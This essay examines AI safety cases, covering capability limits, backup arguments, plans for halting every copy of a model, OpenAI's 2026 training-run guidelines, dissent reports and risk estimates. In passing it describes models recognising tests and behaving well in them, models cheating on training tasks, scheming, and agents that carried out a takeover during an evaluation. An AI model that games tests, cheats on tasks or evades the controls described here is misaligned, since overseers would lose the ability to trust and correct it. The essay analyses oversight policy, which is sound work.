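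The steps in a safety case most likely to survive a broken capability limit are those about the model's surroundings. For example, if a bank can reverse any transfer for a week, it can undo a payment error by the model, however capable the model is. Barrett and colleagues' revised safety case for a robot maker includes physical safety measures of this kind.

Control arguments are weaker candidates because they depend on a capability limit of their own. An argument that the model is not inclined to cause harm does not formally need a limit, but a more capable model might also be better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The evidence for this argument could become unreliable at the same time as the limit fails.

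Suppose the limit has a 20% chance of failing before the case expires. If the second argument has a 10% chance of failing, independent of whether the limit fails, there is a 2% chance that both fail. If the second argument's chance of failing rises to 60% when the limit fails, there is a 12% chance that both fail, so the second argument removes less than half of the risk.

Feakins and colleagues would also look for evidence from earlier in development. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions, not because they pass tests without crashing. An AI developer could, for example, change a model's training so that it learns less about biological weapons. The case would still need a limit, since a user could put the missing material into a prompt, but the developer would have a reason to expect low scores before running the test.

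### Planning for a model past the limit

A response plan designed for a 10-hour model would be of little use, because staff will need the plan only if the model turns out to be much more capable. They would then have to stop every copy of the model, trace what it has affected and manage without it, possibly for months.

Stopping every copy is hard without a complete list, as OpenAI found in July. Halting 200 jobs by hand, at three minutes each, would take ten hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the company's 35-second halt. The system tracks all of OpenAI's research jobs in which models produce output. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

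A model may already have influenced other models before it is stopped. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as data it generated or work it graded. Staff could then undo the effects.

The developer must also be able to afford the pause. Anthropic once promised in its policy to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Collman and colleagues found no such promise in the other four policies they reviewed, and Anthropic later removed its own. If a developer has promised customers a new model for the next quarter, the people deciding whether the limit has failed will be under pressure to conclude that it hasn't.

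### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning contain several of these elements. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team has to write a safety case covering alignment training, isolation and real-time monitoring before starting or continuing a training run. The team also uses AI agents to find and repair training tasks on which a model could cheat, and it tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. It stores the agents' interactions, including those from evaluations and internal use, in a form that nobody can alter.

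Someone other than the author then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Letting each reviewer veto a run is much stricter than requiring a majority vote to stop it. Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers independently has an even chance of noticing it. If anyone who notices it vetoes the run, the run stops 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% under a majority vote. The advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same documents and overlook the same flaw.

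If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. This rule covers alerts that nobody reads, but not alerts that responders read and wrongly dismiss, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August is better suited to wrongly dismissed alerts.

The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. The takeover discovered on 5 July would have been such a finding, but the agents responsible were taking an evaluation, and OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training runs. A developer that adopts this rule should apply it to evaluations too.

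Senior leaders are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance reviews. This encourages them to take safety seriously, but also to define "incident" narrowly. Other provisions make a narrow definition harder to get away with. According to 卜, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, auditors get enough access to verify it, and employees can apply to see the original records during an investigation. After a serious incident, the company is supposed to notify affected outsiders quickly and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

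### Can a dissenter inside the company be independent?

Anyone who writes a dissent report has to be willing to upset senior colleagues. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

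It is unclear from the public evidence who is right about their conduct. But the dismissals could weaken dissent reports even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees who are unsure why three colleagues lost their jobs may be more careful about what they write. The three asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such an explanation would remove some of the doubt.

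David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the main problem is the company's culture rather than a missing rule. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a dissent report written in the last days before a launch may change little.

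Outside reviewers have less at stake, but they need access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but judges that they fall short of this promise. Assessors with narrow access may be unable to find an adequate description of the system, as happened to the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case.

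### Updating the case with monitoring data

Feakins and colleagues note that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case until the system retires. They therefore consider it a straw man when some critics assume that a developer writes the case only once. As an example, they cite Bowen and colleagues, who object that "testing can stop" after a developer has confirmed a single compelling case. Tim Kelly was already criticising "shelf-ware" safety cases in 2008.

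AI models need more frequent updates than most machines. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can update a customer's model without notice. They propose a system in which a builder revises the safety case after each round of testing or monitoring, a validator lets a regulator or accredited reviewer check it, and a registry keeps the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, where an error would do far less harm than the attacks considered here.

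In the 40-hour example, the builder could recalculate the expiry date whenever METR published a new doubling time and suspend the case whenever engineers gave the model a new tool.

When the safety case is updated, one serious observation can end it, but a month of clean monitoring data should not extend it. If no user asks the model to carry out a 40-hour attack, the data will be clean even if the model could do it. Only a new capability test should justify a later expiry date.

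A registry would also expose convenient changes to the assumptions. Suppose the newest model's measured horizon is 22 hours. With an elicitation allowance of 2, its real horizon is estimated at 44 hours and the case fails. If somebody then reduces the allowance to 1.8, the estimate falls to 39.6 hours and the case holds. There may be a good technical reason for the change, but a reviewer should be able to see that it came after the measurement.

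### Does a safety case encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could cause harm. A team defending the 40-hour limit could choose a generous threshold and a small elicitation allowance without anyone being dishonest.

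Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They want developers to build the case from a risk assessment that starts early in development, so that they look for hazards before they argue that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. But that decision is weak evidence against using the two together. The counter-cases against DeepMind's scheming case exposed serious gaps in its evidence.

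A dissenter who starts by reading the finished case may be too influenced by it. Given an argument about a 40-hour limit, they will probably question the numbers and may never ask whether time horizon is the right measure. It would help to have the dissenter list the ways the model could cause harm before seeing the case.

### Frameworks without probabilities

Collman and colleagues object more broadly that developers' safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can justify. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed policies current in March 2025 and found that none provided for assigning probabilities to risks or stated how much remaining risk was acceptable. The EU's code of practice has since required its signatories to set an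 acceptable level.

They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, improve the detector, and also avoid the mines you can't yet detect. The policies deal mainly with dangers the companies can foresee. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had left out no threat that posed a substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough.

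To answer the objection in the 40-hour example, the developer needs to estimate the total risk. The developer might add 1% for routes to harm that nobody has listed to the 2% chance that both arguments fail, then compare the 3% total with a maximum chosen beforehand. A critic who puts the unlisted routes at 10% gets a total of 12%, and both sides can see that they disagree only about the unlisted routes.

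These numbers are largely guesses. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish them anyway, so that others can challenge them and the companies can update them. A guess of 3% is easier to challenge than Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away", which described how far a model had to be from a threshold. But a number can also make a guess seem more reliable than it is, as the unexplained 1 in 10,000 in the robot maker's case might.

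Better accounting would not resolve the whole disagreement. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. They expect honest estimates would show that continued scaling is reckless, and suspect this is one reason companies don't publish any.

### Will developers have time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases in time. Such cases thoroughly demonstrate a very low risk of catastrophe. He put companies' chance of success below 20% if AI that outperforms the best human experts arrived within four years. They would need security that could withstand the most capable states and strong evidence that the model was not scheming, and he expected both to be very hard to achieve so quickly.

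Greenblatt also doubted that a company would stop development because it could not make a safety case. The pause might have to last years, and its competitors would be far ahead by then. He thought that a company more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from other developers' models.

Later events partly support Greenblatt. During its two-week training pause in August 2026, OpenAI also held back its largest planned run to collect more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. So a company was willing to delay a major run because it lacked evidence, but two weeks is much shorter than the years Greenblatt had in mind.

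Anthropic took a different position that month, holding that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which makes a long voluntary pause less likely.

Greenblatt has also argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They answer the complaint about purpose but not the one about time.

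A developer that cannot produce a high-assurance case can still adopt the easier parts of one. Calculating an expiry date takes minutes once the tests are done, and naming the observations that would end the case takes little longer. Getting the company to act when the date arrives is harder. If a large developer publishes the expiry date in its framework, along with a promise to stop, California can enforce that commitment.
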